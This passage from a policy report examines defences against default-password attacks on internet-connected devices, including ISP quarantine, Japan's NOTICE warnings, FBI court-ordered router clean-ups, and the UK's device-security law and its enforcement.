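Interviews suggest that people did useful things for partly wrong reasons. Of 60 customers who remembered reading the notice, 22 had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password, and only one mentioned an update. The provider's records show that about a third of quarantined customers had run a virus scanner on their computer, which would not remove an infection from a camera. The provider didn't know which device was infected, so the notice couldn't identify it.

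Quarantine causes problems for the customers placed in it. Under the original notice, 18 of 97 customers said they couldn't work, and five threatened to leave their provider. Under a clearer notice, four of 40 said they couldn't work, and one threatened to leave. Providers pay for the support calls and risk losing customers, while most of the benefit goes to strangers the device would have attacked. Noroozian also concludes, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware*, that quarantine works but is costly. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable before many of them adopt it.

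The 92% is probably too optimistic for today. It depends on a restart removing the malware, and the researchers expected clean-up rates to fall as more malware became able to survive restarts. The provider's list of infected customers also came from Shadowserver, a non-profit that reports hacked devices, and included only around a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own sensors detected. A camera would not appear on such a list if an intruder only watched its feed.

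### Japan's warnings to owners

NOTICE tries to reach owners before their devices are infected. *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025) reports that the project sent providers 61,845 notifications to pass on in fiscal year 2023. The count for Telnet and a similar remote-control service fell 32%, from 2,005 devices in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023.

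That is about 12% a year, which would halve the number every five and a half years. There is no comparison group, and some of these devices would have broken or gone out of use anyway. The decline is also measured from the peak. But people kept connecting new devices with weak passwords, so owners must have fixed more than the 640 that the totals imply. Eto observes that the decline flattens after a while.

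A study of how people react to the warnings helps explain the slow progress. Takashima reports that, in a room furnished like a home, only 5% of participants recognised that the warning email concerned them. About half overlooked it, and about 40% saw it but took it for junk or thought it had nothing to do with them. When participants read it, 83% found it suspicious. Good advice about fake emails may be making genuine warnings less effective.

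Providers told NICT that businesses respond quickly and that private customers are hard to reach. Many private customers can't act because the notice doesn't identify the device, and most don't believe that anything in their home is vulnerable. The programme sends no notice when no remedy exists, so owners of the devices that most need replacing may hear nothing.

The results are much better when one company can fix everything. NICT traced the installer of the flow meters that its logins kept reaching. The installer corrected them, and by March 2024 NICT's logins no longer reached any. For this reason, the programme now also works with makers and system installers.

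Its warnings about infected devices cover only Mirai-type infections, so they miss a growing share of compromised devices. JPCERT/CC reports that by March 2026 only around 30% of the Japanese devices its sensors detected searching for Telnet logins behaved like Mirai. The rest, which included cameras and video recorders, were also compromised.

### Clean-up by court order

Police can go further and remove the malware themselves. In January 2024 the FBI cleaned Ubiquiti routers that Russian military intelligence was using to hide its activity. Criminals had infected them with Moobot, a descendant of Mirai, by logging in with a publicly known default password. With a court's permission, agents used the malware to delete its own files and the stolen data, then changed the routers' settings to block remote management.

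A month earlier, the FBI had removed malware from hundreds of US routers that Volt Typhoon was using, most of them Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. Neither operation required owners to read an email or find a settings page, and the intruder's skill was of no use once the malware was gone.

Neither FBI operation fixed the underlying weakness. Restarting a router in the Volt Typhoon operation removed the protection against reinfection, and resetting a Ubiquiti router to factory settings without choosing a new password restored the publicly known default. The FBI could have set a new password on each router, but that would have locked out the owners.

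US judges have been able to authorise such operations since December 2016, when a change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect. The change lets one judge issue a warrant covering hacked computers in five or more court districts. Senator Ron Wyden tried to stop it, objecting that a single warrant could let the government hack thousands of devices, most of them belonging to crime victims.

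Another objection is that the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place to search and the things to seize, which is difficult when the places are hundreds of homes that investigators know only by their internet addresses. Deleting malware can be described as seizing it, but changing a router's settings is harder to describe that way. The judge hears only the government's side, and owners usually learn about the search afterwards, if the notice reaches them. A mistake could disable a router that someone relies on for an alarm or a medical device.

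A US warrant also gives no authority over routers in other countries. Botnets usually span several countries, so an operation limited to US routers leaves most of the network infected, and one that reaches routers abroad may break another country's law.

Supporters reply that the intruder is already inside, that the FBI tested its commands on the same models beforehand, and that owners can reverse the changes. These are good arguments for deleting a known piece of malware and temporarily blocking an outside login, but much weaker ones for searching files or making permanent changes. A court would have to read each operation's terms to tell which kind it is.

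### The defences side by side

In the table, "strangers" means people who are not already on the same network.

| Defence | Universal default | Poor password chosen by owner or installer | Built-in credential | Leaked credential | Known software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long random password, different for each device | Blocks | Blocks | No effect | Blocks once changed | No effect |
| Limit on login attempts | Slight delay | Helps if the password isn't among the first guesses | No effect | No effect | No effect |
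| Login off the open internet | Blocks strangers | Blocks strangers | Blocks strangers | Blocks strangers, except through a cloud account | Blocks most strangers |
| Multi-factor authentication, where available | Blocks | Blocks | Often bypassed | Blocks, except stolen sessions | Usually no effect |
| Separate network | Limits spread | Limits spread | Limits spread | Limits spread | Limits spread |
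| Automatic updates | Only if the update forces a change | Only if the update forces a change | Fixes, if the maker removes it | No effect | Fixes |
| Replacing an unsupported device | Fixes, if the new one has a unique password | Only with a better password | Usually fixes | Only with a new password | Fixes, while support lasts |
| Quarantine by the provider | Contains an infection | Contains an infection | Contains an infection | Contains an infection | Contains an infection |
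| NOTICE-style warnings | Finds many | Finds the commonest | Finds some, but the owner can't change them | Misses nearly all | Finds selected flaws |
| Court-ordered clean-up | Removes malware, password stays | Removes malware, password stays | Removes malware, credential stays | Removes malware, credential stays | Removes malware, flaw stays |

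## Laws on device passwords and whether they work

A law can require makers to stop shipping devices with known passwords, whereas most of the defences described so far depend on an owner, a network operator or the police acting after the sale. The UK did this in Part 1 of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, which has applied since 29 April 2024 to new consumer products that can connect to the internet or to other networked products. The detailed requirements are in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), regulations that ministers can change with Parliament's approval.

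The UK government first tried a voluntary code, publishing 13 principles in October 2018 and asking makers to follow them. According to DCMS's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), the share of makers with an adequate way for outsiders to report security flaws rose from 9% in 2018 to 13% a year later. At that rate, the rest would have needed more than 20 years. The government then made three of the principles compulsory, covering passwords, the reporting of flaws and information about updates.

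### What the password rule allows

Under the regulations, each password must be unique to the unit or defined by the user. A password set by the maker can't be a word with a running number, because anyone who owned one unit could work out the others. It also can't be based on public information, or on a unique identifier such as a serial number unless the maker uses an accepted method of encryption or keyed hashing. Nor can it be guessable in any other way that is unacceptable under good industry practice, which means the care expected of a skilled and experienced cryptographer.

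Applied to some common designs, the rule gives these results:

| Design | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| One password for every unit, still valid after setup | No |
| One starting password for every unit, which the owner must replace during setup | Yes |
| A random password printed on each unit's label | Yes |
| The serial number written backwards | No |
| The serial number put through an accepted keyed hash | Yes |
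| A password the owner chooses, however weak | Yes |
| A hidden technician's password, identical in every unit | No |
| A cryptographic key, identical in every unit | Yes, because the rule doesn't count keys as passwords |

In keyed hashing, the factory runs the serial number and a secret key through a standard function whose output looks random. Someone who reads the serial number off the box can't reproduce the password without the key. That protection fails if the key is stored in every unit. The regulations don't specify where makers must keep the key, but a maker that stored it in the product would struggle to defend that as good practice.

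The rule applies only once a device has left its "factory default state", the state it is in after production or a reset. A shared starting password is therefore lawful if setup replaces it. But if someone plugs in a camera that accepts logins before setup and never sets it up, a stranger could log in with the starting password, and the maker could argue that the rule didn't yet apply.

The larger gap is that the ban on guessable passwords covers only those the maker sets, so owners can still choose weak ones. NICT found the same weakness in some certified devices in Japan. A maker can also comply with the UK rule by following two clauses of a European standard, ETSI EN 303 645. Another clause requires most devices to resist repeated guessing, but the UK left it out of its regulations.

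The UK password rule excludes keys, so the simulated camera that Guan and colleagues' worm entered through a built-in key could have passed.

### What makers must publish

Makers must publish at least one contact for reporting security problems and state when people who report one will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates. This information must be in English, free, and available without having to request it or give personal details. The regulations don't require makers to fix the problems reported.

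Makers must also publish how long a product will receive security updates, as a minimum period with an end date. On the maker's own website, the period must be as prominent as the product's main features. A maker may extend it but can't shorten it. The period can be any length, so a maker that promises only one month of updates still complies.

Consumers were rarely told how long a product would get updates. DCMS cites a 2020 University College London study of 270 common products, which found that consumers got no clear information on this. Which? found much the same. Repeating either check on products now on sale would be an easy way to test this part of the law.

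### Who is liable, and for what

The Act treats a company as the manufacturer if it makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. This includes a company that puts its brand on somebody else's camera. If a product has more than one manufacturer, each has to meet the requirements. That matters for cameras like Dahua's, which several other brands sell. Importers and distributors, including shops, must not supply a product if they know, or ought to know, that the manufacturer has failed to comply.

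Every product must come with a statement of compliance or a summary of one. The signed statement identifies the product and its makers and gives the update period. The manufacturer declares in the statement that, in its opinion, it has met the requirements. Nobody outside the company has to test the product, as InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* points out. The manufacturer must keep a copy of the statement for ten years or for the update period, whichever is longer. *Regulations*, the government's guidance for businesses, allows the statement to be digital.

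These duties don't apply to most installers. DCMS gives the example of an electrician who buys a smart sound system from an ordinary online shop and fits it in a family's home. The electrician owned the product and passed it on, but isn't a distributor, because consumers can buy the same product themselves. But a company that sells a bespoke system only with installation included is a distributor.

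This exemption spares small businesses some paperwork, but it also means the Act does little about an installer who sets the same private password for many customers, as one probably did with some of the cameras in CameraSwarm. The maker has met its obligation once the setup process asks for a new password.

### Products outside the Act

The regulations exempt medical devices, electric-vehicle charge points and approved smart meters, which have their own rules. They also exempt desktop and laptop computers, and tablets that can't use a mobile network, unless the maker designed them only for children under 14. They do cover smartphones. In Northern Ireland, the regulations don't apply to products covered by certain EU product laws.

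The Act also excludes most used products. A shop that resells an old camera has no duties under the Act unless the maker, or someone acting for the maker, reconditioned the camera. Private sales don't count as supply. The exemption therefore covers a common way for old default passwords to reach new owners.

### Whether business firewalls are covered

*Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, Section 54* (2022) does not cover a product sold to businesses unless identical products are available to consumers. DCMS gives the example of a smart camera that one distributor sells only to companies. If another distributor offers the same make and model to the public, both distributors have to comply.

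A small-office firewall could fall under the Act because a single shop offers the model to the public. A large firewall sold only through business suppliers would not, and neither would most office telephone systems or video-conferencing units. The 2010 login test found its highest rates of default passwords in video-conferencing units and office equipment, so the Act leaves out some of the product types that did worst in it.

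The government accepts there is a gap. In 2022 it published security principles for makers of business devices, but awareness and uptake stayed low. *Call for views on the cyber security of enterprise connected devices* (2025) proposes turning the principles into a voluntary code, and reports that about 58% of UK businesses require no security checks when they buy new connected devices. The draft code would require credentials to be unique to the device or set by the user after initial setup. Its open-ended list of example devices includes printers, internet telephones and room-booking displays, but not firewalls.

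DSIT's *Government response to the call for views on enterprise connected device security* (2026) reports that 78% of the 98 people and organisations that answered the question about legislation wanted new legal duties for makers. Respondents chose to take part, and a quarter of the organisations sold security services, so the figure isn't a representative measure of opinion among British businesses. In April 2026 the government committed to assessing options for regulation, but not to adopting any.

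Extending the password rule to firewalls would be only a partial fix. In the FortiGate campaign, it would have eliminated any guessable factory passwords, but not those that administrators chose. Requiring a second proof of identity on the management page would have protected against both.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is £10 million or, for companies with worldwide revenue above £250 million, 4% of that revenue. If the breach continues after the deadline in the penalty notice, the company can owe up to £20,000 more for each day, with no limit on the total. Officials can also order a company to comply, to stop selling a product or to recall it, and ignoring such an order is a crime.

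The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national product regulator, enforces the Act. In its report for the year to March 2026, OPSS says it completed more than 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 makers' policies on reporting flaws. It bought products such as smart locks, plugs, thermostats and children's devices to test. It supported "corrective action" where it found breaches, and says part of the year's work was building evidence for future enforcement. The report doesn't mention a fine under the Act.

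The published notices show the same pattern. OPSS lists 15 formal actions for April to September 2025 and five for the following six months. None of the 20 was taken under the connected-device law. They concern glass, plywood, toys and similar goods. One involves a network cable, because of how it burns.

OPSS's report doesn't say how many products failed. OPSS did publish figures for toughened glass: it inspected 28 manufacturers, and all of them initially failed to produce a compliant declaration of performance. OPSS had reason to expect problems with glass, so compliance there may be worse than for cameras. But the result shows the risk of relying on makers' own declarations, which were wrong or missing until someone asked for them.

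One hundred assessments a year is a fair number for this market. DSIT's researchers listed 394 makers, so 200 policy checks could have covered about half of them at one check each. The checks provide little information about sellers that were never on such a list.

### The 2025 amendments and the review

Ministers have amended the regulations twice. One amendment, in force since 25 February 2025, exempts cars, motorcycles and farm vehicles, most of which have their own security rules. The other, in force since 4 December 2025, lets a product meet all three requirements by carrying a valid security label from Japan or Singapore. A labelled product also doesn't need a UK statement of compliance.

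The UK accepts Singapore's label at any level, including the lowest, which is based on the maker's own declaration. This saves makers from doing the paperwork twice, but it doesn't add an independent test. The UK government announced the agreement in October 2025 in *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards, boosting growth and protecting consumers*, along with a wider labelling initiative that includes Australia, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

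The regulations require a published review before the end of April 2029, and an interim review has already begun. The IoT Security Foundation arranged for its members to meet officials on 14 August 2026 to discuss the law's costs, its effects on businesses and consumers, and how Britain should respond to the EU's newer rules.

### Rules in other countries

California arguably set minimum security requirements for consumer devices before the UK did, although the UK government's announcement describes its law as the first anywhere to do so. California's law, SB 327, took effect on 1 January 2020, but it is written as a general duty of "reasonable" security that includes a password test.

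| Place | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Binds makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | In force since April 2024 | Yes, for consumer devices |
| California | SB 327 | In force since January 2020 | Yes, for home and business devices |
| EU | Security rules for radio equipment | In force since August 2025 | Yes, for wireless products that can use the internet |
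| EU | Cyber Resilience Act | Most duties due in December 2027 | Yes, for most hardware and software |
| Australia | Smart-device security standards | In force since March 2026 | Yes, for consumer devices |
| Singapore | Security requirement for home routers | In force since April 2021 | Yes, for home routers |
| Singapore | Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | Running since October 2020 | No, a label (except for routers) |
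| Japan | Technical standard for network equipment | In force since April 2020 | Yes, for devices connected directly to a carrier's network |
| Japan | JC-STAR | Running since March 2025 | No, a label |
| India | Security testing of surveillance cameras | In force since April 2025 | Yes, for cameras |
| India | Code of practice for consumer devices | Published in 2021 | No |
| South Korea | Technical standard for network cameras | In force since 2019 | Yes, for cameras |
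| South Korea | Security certification for connected devices | Running | No, a label |

California's password test applies when a device has a login that works from outside the local network. The maker can meet it by giving each unit a unique password or by making the user create a new login before first use. The law isn't limited to consumer products, so it normally covers a firewall sold in California. It sets no specific fine and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and local government lawyers. Owners can't sue under it, and it has produced no widely reported case.

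The EU's radio rules apply to products placed on the market since 1 August 2025. The technical standard that makers use to show compliance covers passwords, though the rules themselves don't mention them directly. If a product lets its owner use it without a password, the maker can't rely on that standard alone and needs an outside body to assess the product. A firewall with only cable connections isn't radio equipment, so these rules don't cover it.

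The Cyber Resilience Act closes that gap. It requires secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, and makers must provide updates for at least five years unless the product is normally used for less time. Firewalls are on a list of products that an outside body must assess. Routers, security cameras and baby monitors are on a lower list, and their makers can assess the products themselves if they follow an approved standard. Fines reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

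Under the Act's timetable, a duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting was to start on 11 September 2026, and most of its other provisions on 11 December 2027. The European Commission was still consulting on guidance to the Act in April 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

Australia published a voluntary code in 2020, and India did the same in 2021. Australia later adopted legally binding standards, which its Department of Home Affairs says closely follow the British regulations. Both countries' rules impose the same three duties, and both password rules apply once a device has left its factory state.

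Labels work by letting buyers choose products that have them, but careless makers don't have to apply for one. A government can change that by requiring the label, as Singapore did for home routers. Singapore will raise that requirement from the lowest of the scheme's four levels to the second by the end of 2027, according to CAICT's *Singapore* (2026). By contrast, a 2024 draft of Japan's scheme, summarised in the Product Compliance Institute's *Japan* (2024), kept the label voluntary and let makers declare their own compliance at the lower levels. It reserved independent tests for the higher levels, which were meant particularly for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

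India has gone furthest in checking devices. Since 9 April 2025, makers of internet-connected surveillance cameras have had to submit them for laboratory security tests before selling them in India.

### Devices that are already in use

Almost all of these laws cover only new sales. Suppose a country has a perfect law and owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, regardless of age. After two years, 81% of the old devices remain. Half remain after six and a half years, and about 35% after ten. At that rate, about 76% of the devices that were in British homes in April 2024 would still be there.

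How long old devices stay in use depends on which ones people replace. If people replaced the oldest tenth each year, the last of the old devices would be gone in the tenth year. Real homes probably don't replace devices so strictly by age. A broken camera gets replaced, but a working recorder in a cupboard can be forgotten for 15 years, with its password never changed.

The Cyber Resilience Act has the same limit. Most of it does not apply to products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes them, though the duty to report exploited flaws does cover them.

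### Whether weak passwords have become rarer

Nobody appears to have published a causal study of any of these laws. The evidence is indirect, and some of it shows only that weak passwords were a problem.

The best-known British example predates the law. In 2021 Which? filled a test home with connected devices and, in the busiest week, in June, counted 12,807 scans and attacks against them. Of these, 2,435 were attempts to log in with a weak default username and password, about 14 an hour. Most failed, but an intruder got into a cheap wireless camera bought through Amazon. If Which? repeated the experiment today, it would probably record at least as many attempts, since attackers don't check which country's rules a camera meets. But a law can reduce the number of devices they get into.

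UK evidence on whether the law works consists of manufacturers' own statements and some unpublished test results. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT Infographic Summary of manufacturer survey* reports how many of the few manufacturers that responded expected to comply by April 2024. In the foreword to an industry report that November, the IoT Security Foundation (2024) says the law's effects are becoming visible, but that is an impression from inside the industry. OPSS's product assessments would be better evidence if it published how many products passed.

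Japan comes closest to measuring whether password rules work, because NICT tests real logins. In December 2025, fewer than 10% of the devices it could log in to through a web page had gone on sale since the national standard took effect. Older devices have had longer to accumulate, so newer ones would be a minority even if they were just as weak. If a tenth of devices are replaced each year, about 45% of those in use by then would have been newer than the standard, and equally weak devices would have made up the same share of those NICT got into. At that replacement rate, a share below 10% means that a newer device was at most about a seventh as likely to be open.

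The replacement rate is an assumption, and the standard isn't the only possible cause. Makers everywhere were moving logins to cloud accounts in the same years, and newer devices may more often be behind a router. Still, the gap is large enough that the standard probably explains part of it. The EU's rules, the British law and the general trend could each explain the results of the Dutch experiment with current bestsellers equally well.

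South Korea's experience is a reason for caution about how well these laws work. Since 2019 it has required network cameras to make users change the initial password, yet simple passwords were among the weaknesses in the mass hacking of cameras that police uncovered in 2025. Some of the cameras were probably older than the rule or bought directly from abroad, and the owners of others may have changed the password, as required, to one just as easy to guess. The accounts of the case don't give the cameras' ages.

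A before-and-after comparison in Britain would be difficult because Britain hasn't given anyone the legal permission to test strangers' logins that Japan gave NICT. Comparing Britain with its neighbours would also be misleading. A maker that changes its factory software for British buyers will often ship the same version everywhere, so devices in other countries would improve too, and the law would look ineffective even if it had worked well.

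Counts of botnet attacks don't show whether the British law works either, because devices in countries with no such law can flood a British website. The average British home had nine connected products in 2021, which makes about 250 million across 28 million households. That is 2% of the 12.9 billion that DCMS estimates were in use worldwide. The record attacks of 2025 therefore don't show that the law failed.

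### Self-declaration, marketplaces and one narrow rule

Critics of the British approach point out that makers certify their own compliance. A careless maker can sign the statement without reading it, and a careful one would have avoided universal default passwords anyway. The signature is still useful because it names a responsible company and makes it harder for that company to plead ignorance later. But it deters only if somebody checks, and so far the public record contains advice and corrections, not penalties.

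Online marketplaces are the more serious problem. A seller abroad can list a camera under a new brand, ship it straight to a buyer, and disappear when the regulator contacts them. The Act makes importers and distributors liable, but a platform that only hosts the listing can argue that it is neither. In OPSS's toy cases, for example, several notices went to sellers based in China, and the practical result in each was that the marketplace took the listing down.

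In the ten-year example, if one in five replacement devices also came with a known password, about 48% of devices would be weak after ten years instead of 35%, and the share would never fall below 20%.

The government has new powers over marketplaces under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 and is consulting on how to use them. Which? calls the warehouses that store and dispatch goods for online sellers a "notorious regulatory blind spot" and supports placing legal duties on them. These reforms are mainly about physical safety, and it isn't settled whether they will cover a camera whose only fault is its password.

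The third complaint, that the law deals with a single weakness, is accurate. The law does nothing about leaked passwords, does little about those that owners choose, and requires no updates. An attacker with an AI agent can turn to any of these weaknesses instead. DCMS's answer was to begin with the few principles expected to protect consumers most, and Mirai is at least evidence for a password rule.

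A narrow rule is also easier to enforce. A duty of "reasonable" security, or one that depends on the maker's own assessment of risk, leaves room for long disputes between experts. A universal default password is the most common breach and the easiest to prove. An inspector can buy two units of the same camera, set them up and try the first one's password on the second. This takes an afternoon and no laboratory, so a consumer group or journalist could also do it to check the regulator's work. Detecting a password derived from the serial number takes more units and some skill, and the "guessable" test will need a cryptographer's opinion in hard cases.
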